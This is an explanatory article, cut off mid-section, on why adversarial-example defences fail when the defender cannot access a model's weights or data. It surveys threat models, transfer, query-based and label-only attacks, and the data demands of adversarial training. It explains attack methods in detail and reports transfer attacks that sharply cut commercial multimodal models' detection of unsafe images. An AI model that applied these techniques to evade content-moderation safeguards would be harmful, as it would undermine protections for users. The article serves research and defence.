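# Why adversarial defences fail when the model and its training data are out of reach

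## What attackers and defenders can see of a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. The altered picture looks the same to a person as the original, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a list of classes) puts it in the wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers have also made adversarial examples from sound recordings, text, malware and network traffic. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the simple classifiers in spam filters as early as 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks.

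Researchers have proposed hundreds of adversarial defences. How well a defence works depends heavily on how much the attacker and the defender each know about the model. The defender's knowledge gets far less attention than the attacker's.

### One picture and the general formula

The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a photograph. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*. The pattern changed no value in the image by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

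The noise-like pattern is calculated using the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The network's loss measures how wrong its answer is. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moved every pixel by the full 0.007 in the direction that raises the loss.

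One explanation for why such a small change matters is that networks behave more linearly than one might expect. Take a single unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε × m × n. With 100,000 inputs and ε = 0.007, that is 700 times the size of a typical weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. This explanation also accounts for how little computation the attack needs.

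In general terms, let f be the classifier, x an input and y its true label. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between the two images may not exceed ε. The field's usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its ℓ∞ budget is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness.

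The budget is meant to keep the right answer the same, but it does this imperfectly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to a small group of people and estimated that roughly one in ten no longer fitted its original label. A perfect score on this test is therefore not a realistic goal.

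Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them within the budget. The two can be very far apart for an undefended network. One simple network for recognising handwritten digits fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack. Defended models have much higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. That model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model.

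### What adversarial training asks of the defender

Nearly all of the models in that comparison owe their robustness to adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues already used a simple version. The form that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

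min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximisation problem by finding the permitted change that most increases the current model's loss. The defender solves the outer minimisation problem by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that worst change.

In practice, the training program alternates between altering images and updating the model's weights. For each image in a batch, it starts from a random point within the budget and takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. The program then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels, and moves on to the next batch. On CIFAR-10, Mądry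 and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each, within a budget of eight.

The program cannot solve the inner problem exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks. If it could, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the model on those images. Restarting the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images led to peaks of very similar height, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that the search does not miss much.

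The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. A robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper bound, because a better attack may always lower it.

All of this asks a good deal of the defender:

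- **The weights.** Training consists of changing them, so a defender who cannot change them cannot train.
- **Gradients.** The program needs them with respect to the input, to build each attack, and again with respect to the weights, to learn from it.
- **Labelled data.** The inner problem refers to the true label y, and robust models need more examples than ordinary ones.
- **Computation.** A ten-step attack makes each training step nine times as expensive, by the reckoning of Bartoldson and colleagues. Their best model, at 74% robust accuracy, took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and this for pictures the size of a thumbnail.

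The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, some assigned every image to the same class.

### Whose box is black?

Claims about security mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show the defence to be wrong. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. "Gray-box" describes any level of access between these two.

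Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises papers for using the same word for different assumptions. "White-box" is one such word. NIST includes the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, whereas Carlini and colleagues define white-box access by the model and its parameters, and mention the training data as something a black-box attacker might have.

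A worse ambiguity is that these terms nearly always describe what the attacker can see of the model, although the defender's view can be limited too. A "black-box defence" can therefore be either of two very different things. It might be a defence against an attacker who sees only outputs, built by a firm that owns the model and can retrain it at will. Or it might be a defence built by someone who sees only the outputs of a model that belongs to somebody else.

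The table lists the main situations. In it, "the other side's model" means the protected model for an attacker and the surrogate for a defender. The surrogate is a stand-in that the attacker has full access to and may have used to prepare the attack.

| Who, and in what situation | Protected model's weights | Its training data | Its outputs | The other side's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender: a firm protecting a classifier it trained itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
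| Defender: a firm that adapted a downloaded model to its own task | Yes | Only what it added | Yes | No |
| Defender: a customer protecting a bought-in API | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker: anyone with a copy of an openly released model | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Attacker: a user of a cloud classification service | No | No | Yes | Only through its answers |
| Attacker: someone who submits a file and never learns the verdict | No | No | No | No |

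The customer with the API and the attacker using the cloud service have the same entries in the first three columns of the table, so the customer knows no more about the model than the attacker does. But the customer sits between the attacker and the model, and can alter an input before the model receives it, record what arrives, or withhold part of the answer. No defender in the table can see the attacker's surrogate model.

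### Why researchers give the attacker everything

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that defences are most commonly tested in the white-box setting, where the attacker sees the model's weights. There are two good reasons for this, even though so many attackers see only outputs.

Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, because designs leak, staff leave and products get taken apart. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, similar to an encryption key, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, since an attacker who knows roughly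 what the output should be can recover the vector by subtraction.

The other reason is that an attacker who holds the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, because they can send queries to their own copy. So if the best possible white-box attack fails, every weaker attack fails too. One white-box test then covers many kinds of attackers, including ones nobody has thought of.

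A white-box attack may fall short of the best possible one because some defences leave the model as easy to fool as before but make its gradients point in useless directions. This is called gradient masking. An attack that follows the gradients then fails and the defence looks strong, but an attacker who works from the model's outputs or from a surrogate can still fool the model. Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking if the attack used in training is too weak. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend also running attacks that use no gradients, because if these beat the white-box attack, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

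This is why researchers insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. An adaptive attacker does not need the model's weights. Someone with only black-box access can plan for a filter if they know it sits in front of the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that a threat model grant the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries.

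Adaptive attacks are hard to do well, even for people who try. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers that tested against one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from the leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had already been tested against some adaptive attack. They got round all thirteen, and most of the defences turned out to add no robustness.

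A defence that passes the white-box test should also be safe against weaker attackers, but one that fails may still withstand them, so a claim that a defence fails applies to a particular attacker. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 45.8% accurate under the strongest attack computed on its own weights. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, when the copy had ordinary training. Later attackers have improved on these early transferred attacks, so the gap should not be taken as fixed.

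### What outsiders can reach in practice

The best evidence on what attackers can access in real systems comes from a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they gave an anonymous 43-question survey to people who work directly with AI models or their data, recruiting through social media, professional Slack groups and LinkedIn. Of the 271 participants, about half had models in production. Each participant described one project and said whether third parties could access its training data, its inputs at the time of use, its weights and its outputs.

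The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but withheld the weights and training data. This gives an attacker textbook black-box access. The next most common, at 25.1%, gave outsiders no access. A further 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but didn't show them the outputs. Only 1.8% of respondents, or about five people, opened all four components, and another 1.8% opened everything except the training data.

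These percentages somewhat understate the pattern because the total includes 68 people who left at least one of the four questions blank. Among the 203 who answered all four, about 44% gave outsiders access to queries and outputs, and about a third gave them no access.

Grosse and colleagues also compared respondents' answers with the conditions that particular attacks require. A white-box attack with adversarial examples was feasible against 4.1% of the systems and a black-box one against 34.6%. The black-box figure needs some care because the number of permitted queries varied widely. About 15.6% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed 100 to 1,000, the range that most of the published query attacks in their comparison needed.

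The survey's respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, who reported on their own systems. The margin of error is reported as around 6%, so the figures for rare categories are only a rough indication. Practitioners can report only the routes they know about, so true exposure may be higher. More than half worked with inputs of no more than 1,000 features, much smaller than the photographs on which researchers have tested most published attacks. These limitations don't undermine the main finding, because the gap between 4.1% and 34.6% is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

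Attackers rarely have the full access that the white-box standard gives them, but they can succeed with much less. Deep networks remain vulnerable to attackers who see only confidence scores, or only the final label, and NIST reports that recent query attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Other attackers build the attack on a surrogate model and send the target no queries while preparing it.

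Defenders are in the opposite position. The survey did not ask what respondents could see of models they had obtained from others, but 48.1% took a third party's model and trained it further on their own data, and only about a quarter said they used no third-party models. A firm that further trains a third party's model may well hold the weights without ever having seen most of the data behind them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to them, and concluded that defences of the kind researchers publish had done little for security in practice because real deployments so often violate their assumptions. Its main example was the small perturbation budget. The assumption that the defender can retrain the model is just as unreliable. A customer who has only an API cannot adversarially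 train the model behind it, however much data and computing power they have.

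## How attacks work without access to the weights

An attacker without a model's weights cannot compute its gradients, so they cannot directly tell how to change each pixel to fool it. They can instead use another model's gradients and hope the resulting input also fools the target, or send inputs to the target and use its outputs to estimate which changes will work. The second method needs only the outputs that the service normally returns, and the first can work without them.

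### Why an attack on one model fools another

A transfer attack, prepared on a surrogate model and then used on the target, works even against a malware filter that the attacker cannot query.

The simplest explanation for transfer is that models trained on the same task put the boundaries between classes in nearly the same places. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, using a neural network and two simpler kinds of classifier on handwritten digits and Android malware. They moved in a straight line from a test input until each model changed its answer, then compared the distances. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either boundary. An attacker who goes a little way past the surrogate's boundary has therefore usually crossed the target's too, which is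 why attackers who want transfer make a larger change than the smallest one that fools the surrogate.

In one comparison, the surrogate's decision boundary lay on average 1.64 units from the input in the direction of the attack. The boundary of a second ordinary network was 0.32 units away from the surrogate's, and that of a network with an early form of adversarial training was 0.63 units away. A change of about 2.3 units would therefore normally be enough to cross even the defended network's boundary, and the experiment allowed changes of up to 5 units.

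The attacker also doesn't need to find one particular direction in which to change the input. For two simple digit-recognition networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular changes that fooled the surrogate, about 25 of which also fooled the target. For convolutional networks, which are designed for images, they found only about 15 that fooled the surrogate, about 2 of which also fooled the target.

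Gradients give a more exact account. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the loss as a straight line over the short distance that the budget allows. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ε the budget under the ℓ2 norm. The best white-box attack then raises the target's loss by ε‖g‖. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient instead raises it by

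ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is 0.3, the transfer attack has 30% of the white-box effect, and a budget a little over three times as large makes up the difference.

A cosine of 0.3 is high for a 784-pixel image, where two random directions typically have a cosine of a few hundredths. Even a mediocre surrogate therefore helps an attacker much more than a random change, which is almost useless.

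The size of the gradient g in the formula depends only on the target model. Demontis and colleagues found that models with stronger regularisation (a training penalty that discourages large weights) had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack, but a defender can use this only if they can retrain the model.

The surrogate's complexity also affects how well attacks transfer, although it does not appear in the formula. A surrogate that fits its training data very closely tends to have a loss with many small peaks. An attack can stop at one of these peaks, and the target may not have a peak there, so attacks made on simpler surrogates usually transfer better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) makes the same connection through smoothness, since a smoother surrogate should have fewer separate peaks within the perturbation budget. An attacker who cannot copy the target exactly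 should therefore not simply pick the most powerful model available.

### Shared features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similar gradient directions of separately trained models to the training data. Photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct label but that a tiny change can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

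In its main experiment, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" alters each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network puts it in a wrong class, then labels it with that class. To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled. The paper then trains a new network on this collection and tests it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% right when the wrong classes had been chosen at random, and 43.7% when every class had been swapped for one particular other class. Guessing would score 10%. The network must have learned from the adversarial changes, so they carry real information about the classes. The second result is the stronger evidence for this, because in that case everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer.

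If the patterns are in the data, any two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network architectures. The better an architecture learned from the mislabelled images, the more often attacks prepared on ResNet-50, a standard network, also fooled ordinary models of that architecture. They do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. Another researcher had built some that exploit no useful pattern, but those did not transfer to other networks.

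Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the mechanism inside the network. A network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Changing one concept therefore slightly changes others, and an attack can add up many of these small changes. The same attack should work on a second network if its concepts overlap in similar ways.

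In a test of this theory on small toy networks, attacks transferred more often from one network to another when the training data had more structure. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. With weaker correlations 33% did, and with none only 5%. In image classifiers trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, the overlaps between classes were also similar, as the theory predicts.

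These accounts are reasonably compatible, because the data determine much of what a network learns, and the nearby boundaries and aligned gradients follow from that.

### What weakens transfer

If shared data and shared goals produce transfer, changing the goal should reduce it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares two networks of the same design, one trained on labelled pictures and the other by contrastive training, in which a network learns to match altered versions of the same picture. Attacks aimed at one network had little effect on the other. This limits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, because it suggests that non-robust features are useful mainly to networks with the same kind of training.

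Tramèr and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear classifier and a slightly more complex one. Transfer is therefore common but not guaranteed, and a model that is easy to fool directly could in principle be hard to fool by transfer. To exploit this, a defender has to make the model unlike the attacker's surrogate models without ever seeing them.

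### Training a surrogate on the target's own answers

In early transfer attacks, the attacker needed a large labelled dataset to train a surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that the attacker could instead get the labels by querying the target.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier on MetaMind, an online service that trained models automatically from uploaded data. They uploaded 50,000 digits and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could send it inputs and read the labels, but knew nothing about its design. They had the classifier label 150 digits from outside its training data, then trained a substitute model on those labels. Next, they generated synthetic digits by shifting the existing ones in directions where the substitute's output changed quickly, had MetaMind label these too, and trained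 the substitute again. After six rounds, the substitute classified 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly.

MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples prepared on this substitute. Papernot and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. The resulting substitute classified only 67.00% of ordinary digits correctly, yet MetaMind still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. A surrogate can therefore be a poor classifier and still be useful to an attacker, provided its decision boundaries are roughly where the target's are.

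The method also gets round gradient masking, because the attacker uses only the substitute's gradients.

The headline rate comes from a 2016 attack on an easy task, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, although the digits stayed legible. The synthetic set doubled in every round, growing from 100 digits to 6,400. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that the approach had worked where members of a class look much alike, and that nobody had yet shown that it scaled to varied photographs.

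Other targets needed fewer queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that an attacker with labels for 800 inputs could make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples. It also reports that adversarial examples transfer between quite different kinds of model, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, so the attacker does not need to know the target's type.

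Later methods need no starting examples either. In data-free model copying, one network generates inputs for the target, and a second network learns to reproduce the target's outputs. This usually takes many more queries. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, and they expect progress in model copying to make transfer attacks stronger too.

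### Estimating a gradient from scores

A query attack works directly on the target and needs no surrogate. Score-based attacks use the confidence scores the target returns, such as "panda 57.7%", while decision-based attacks use only the final label.

With scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. They move one pixel up slightly, then down slightly, and see how much the loss differs. For pixel i and a small step h, the estimate is

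∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h,

where L is a loss that the attacker computes from the returned scores, and eᵢ means "change pixel i and leave the rest alone". Optimisation that relies on such differences instead of true gradients is called zeroth-order optimisation.

Take an input that consists of only two numbers, x = (1, 2), where the loss is 7. The attacker does not know the formula that produces the loss. They choose h = 0.1 and send four inputs:

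- (1.1, 2) gives a loss of 7.81 and (0.9, 2) gives 6.21. The slope in the first number is 1.60 / 0.2 = 8.
- (1, 2.1) gives 7.30 and (1, 1.9) gives 6.70. The slope in the second number is 0.60 / 0.2 = 3.

The attacker's four queries give an estimated gradient of (8, 3). Both entries are positive, so the attacker increases both numbers. If each can change by at most 0.1, the new input is (1.1, 2.1) and its loss is 8.14, close to the 8.1 predicted from the slopes. The hidden formula in this example was x₁² + 3x₁x₂, whose true gradient at (1, 2) is exactly (8, 3).

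The attack can also compare each shifted input with the original instead of shifting both ways. This takes three queries here instead of four but is less accurate, giving 8.1 for the first slope.

Photographs contain far more than two numbers, so estimating a gradient takes far more queries. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives 120,001 queries for one gradient of a 200 × 200 colour picture with the one-sided version and 240,000 with the symmetric one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, give 536,406 for a 299 × 299 picture, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. They made the method workable by updating a few pixels at a time, starting with those that matter most, and by searching for a coarse change before refining it. The resulting attacks did about as well as the leading white-box attack at the time.

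Early attacks that aimed for one particular wrong answer on large photographs took on the order of millions of queries, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). The paper's own method shifts all the pixels at once in random directions, tests which shifts help, and averages the results to estimate how to change the image. This estimate is rougher but takes far fewer queries. The method also succeeded against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that recognised several thousand classes and returned scores for at most ten of them.

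Some newer attacks do not estimate a gradient. They try a change, keep it if the score moves toward the attacker's goal, and otherwise try another. Suya and colleagues rank these random searches as the strongest score-based attacks within a fixed budget.

### Working from labels alone

An owner might respond by hiding the scores. This breaks the finite-difference estimate, because a tiny shift in one pixel almost never changes the label, so almost every estimated slope is zero.

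Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts with an image that the target model already misclassifies. The image need not resemble the original, and random noise will often do. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, they start with an image of that class. The attack then moves the image towards the original in small steps while keeping it misclassified.

At each step, the attack first moves the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same, then queries the target for a label. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original and queries again. It keeps the moves that leave the label wrong and discards the others. The image gradually moves along the boundary towards the original, until it looks like the original to a person but still gets the wrong label.

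The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of those steps should stay on the wrong side. When far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It stops when it can get no closer to the original.

The attack works surprisingly well given how little information it uses. On three large networks that classify photographs, the typical change it made to an image was smaller than that of one leading white-box attack and only slightly larger than that of another.

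Attacks that see only the model's label need many queries because each answer is a single yes or no. A full-sized photograph typically takes tens of thousands of queries or more. Later attacks use labels more efficiently. For example, an attacker can send many slightly different inputs near the decision boundary and work out which way the boundary faces from which ones fall on each side.

Hiding some of the scores may also help less than it seems to. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to attack a model that reveals only its few highest scores. Their attack was the best so far for that setting, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. Since an attacker can ignore the scores, revealing a few of them can't be safer than revealing the label alone, and the result suggests a gap in the research on attacks that use them.

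### What each route costs

| Route | Data needed | Queries to prepare the attack | What the target must reveal | What the defender could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an independent surrogate | Similar data, or a released model for a similar task | None | Nothing | Only the finished adversarial example |
| Substitute training | 100 to 150 examples in the MetaMind experiments | From 800 to several thousand for simple classifiers | Labels | Many synthetic inputs |
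| Data-free copying | None | Usually far more than substitute training | Labels or scores | A very long run of artificial inputs |
| Score-based queries | The input to be altered | Millions for some early attacks, often under 1,000 now | Scores | Many nearly identical inputs |
| Decision-based queries | The input to be altered and a wrongly classified starting point | Tens of thousands or more for the Boundary Attack, far fewer for recent methods | Labels | Many similar inputs close to a boundary |
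| Surrogate combined with queries | As for transfer | Usually fewer than queries alone | Labels or scores | A shorter run of similar inputs |

An attacker who has both a surrogate and some access to the target will probably combine them. The attacker can use the surrogate to find a good starting point for the queries, or use the target's answers to improve the surrogate. Suya and colleagues found that several reported improvements over older attacks disappeared once the older attacks were given the same resources, including surrogates. Published query counts are therefore an unreliable guide to how many queries a well-equipped attacker would need.

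The table's final column applies only when the defender runs the model and can see the queries. A company may instead ship a model inside protected hardware on the customer's own device, which keeps the weights secret but lets an attacker send unlimited queries unobserved. When the defender can see the queries, an attacker has to consider the risk of detection as well as the cost, and a pure transfer attack avoids almost all of that risk.

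### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

Much of the evidence so far comes from classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, are now a more important target, and few outsiders have the weights of the leading commercial ones.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested transfer attacks on 24 multimodal models, ten of them frontier commercial models. They altered each picture to make the model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker, which is harder than causing just any mistake. They prepared the attacks on openly available models, without querying the targets.

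Within a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 77.2% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 81.6% with Claude 4.6 and 80.9% with Gemini 3.1. The average over the ten commercial models was 77.1%. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the description of the altered picture similar enough to a description of the intended picture, so the exact rates depend on the threshold for similarity.

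Attack success also depends on the perturbation budget. Across six of the commercial models, it averaged 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Real-world attackers do not have to keep to these limits.

The choice of attack made an even larger difference. AnyAttack, published in 2025, succeeded against GPT-5.4 on only 2.3% of pictures. M-Attack, also from 2025, had a reported success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but reached only 29.1% on GPT-5.4. Testing GPT-5.4 with these two methods alone would have made it seem far safer from transfer attacks than it was. Nie and colleagues used the same surrogates as M-Attack, so their higher success rate came from using them better.

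*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists black-box success rates from 2023 of 22% for Google's Bard, 26% for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 45% for GPT-4V and 86% for the Chinese model ERNIE. These figures show that commercial multimodal models were vulnerable from early on. They are harder to compare than newer figures and do not establish a trend, because the experiments used different attacks on different models.

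The attacks also affect tasks other than captioning. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about altered pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. They also tested content moderation, where a model decides whether a picture is unsafe. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably help. On the picture-description task, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% of the time with a high reasoning setting.

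## How much training data a robust model needs

A defender who owns a model can change its weights and so can use adversarial training, but this may work badly with too few labelled examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a large network on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the network withstood attacks on nearly all of those images, but much of this robustness did not carry over to new ones. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, and only 47% under attack.

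Schmidt and colleagues suspected that this was due to the amount of training data rather than the training method, and they explored the idea on artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

In their first model, every example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The centre of the first class is a point θ, and the centre of the second is the opposite point, −θ. To produce an example, flip a fair coin for the label y, start from that class's centre and add Gaussian noise to every number:

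x = yθ + σz,

where z is a list of independent standard normal values and σ sets the noise level. The length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ may be at most c₁ × d^(1/4), where c₁ is a fixed constant whose value the theorem leaves open. In high dimensions, the noise in any single number can therefore be much larger than the signal.

One example is still enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example x by its label y and uses the result, w = yx, as the weights of a linear classifier, which labels a new example +1 if its dot product with w is positive. For a new example of class +1, the signal part of this product is θ · θ = d. The main noise term is the product of the noise in the two examples, and its typical size is σ²√d, which is at most c₁² × d. If c₁ is small enough, the signal outweighs the noise, because weak signals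 from thousands of coordinates add up while the noise mostly cancels. With high probability, this classifier is wrong on at most 1% of new examples.

Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to ε. The best attack moves each number against the sign of its weight, which lowers the product by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so this sum is roughly σd and the attack lowers the product by about εσd. This is more than the whole signal once ε exceeds about 1/σ.

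The learner can reduce the damage by averaging n examples, which divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attack then takes away about εσd/√n, which is less than the signal d only if n is larger than ε²σ². At the highest permitted noise level, this threshold is proportional to ε²√d.

The exact theorem has two cases. If ε is at most ¼ × d^(−1/4), one example is still enough to keep the error under attack at 1% or less. For ε between that value and ¼, it is enough to average

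n ≥ c₂ × ε² × √d

examples, where c₂ is another unspecified constant.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better when θ is drawn at random and σ is at its maximum. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected error under attack is at least ½ × (1 − 1/d), which is close to random guessing. The number of training examples needed therefore grows as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

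The proof of the lower bound depends on how well θ can be estimated from n examples. With few examples, the best estimate is close to zero in every entry. If no entry is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. No algorithm trained on only those n examples can then tell the two classes apart, however much computing power it has. The same change works against every such algorithm, so transfer attacks occur even in this simple model.

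A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. A photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. For the same ε, training on the larger pictures therefore takes about seven times as many examples. Doubling ε quadruples the number of examples needed. These values of √d can be used to compare sample sizes but not to calculate them, because the constants are unknown and ε is in the model's own units.

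### Data for which the gap disappears

In the second model, the Bernoulli model, every entry of an example is +1 or −1. One class has a fixed pattern of d such values, and the other has the opposite pattern. Each entry matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). As before, one training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy.

A linear classifier again needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand attacks of the size that matters here. But for any ε below 1, one example is still enough for a slightly non-linear classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1, whichever has the same sign. Changing a number by less than 1 can't push it past zero, so rounding restores the original exactly.

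The Gaussian result therefore does not apply to every kind of data, although robustness does require extra examples for some kinds, including very simple ones. A defender who knows something useful about their inputs may be able to build that knowledge into the model instead of collecting more examples.

Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to the front of a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. This greatly reduced the number of training images the network needed for good robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs are far from binary.

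Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on data and robustness and also concluded that robust models need more training examples than models that are only accurate, especially when the inputs have many dimensions. They warn that most of the theory rests on simple artificial distributions and that most of the experiments use only images. Numbers from either may therefore not apply to a malware filter.

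### Why the easy clues stop working

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a case where the gap is far larger than √d. An example has d − 1 large entries, each +1 or −1, and one tiny entry. An arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to every pattern of large entries, and the tiny entry is that label scaled down.

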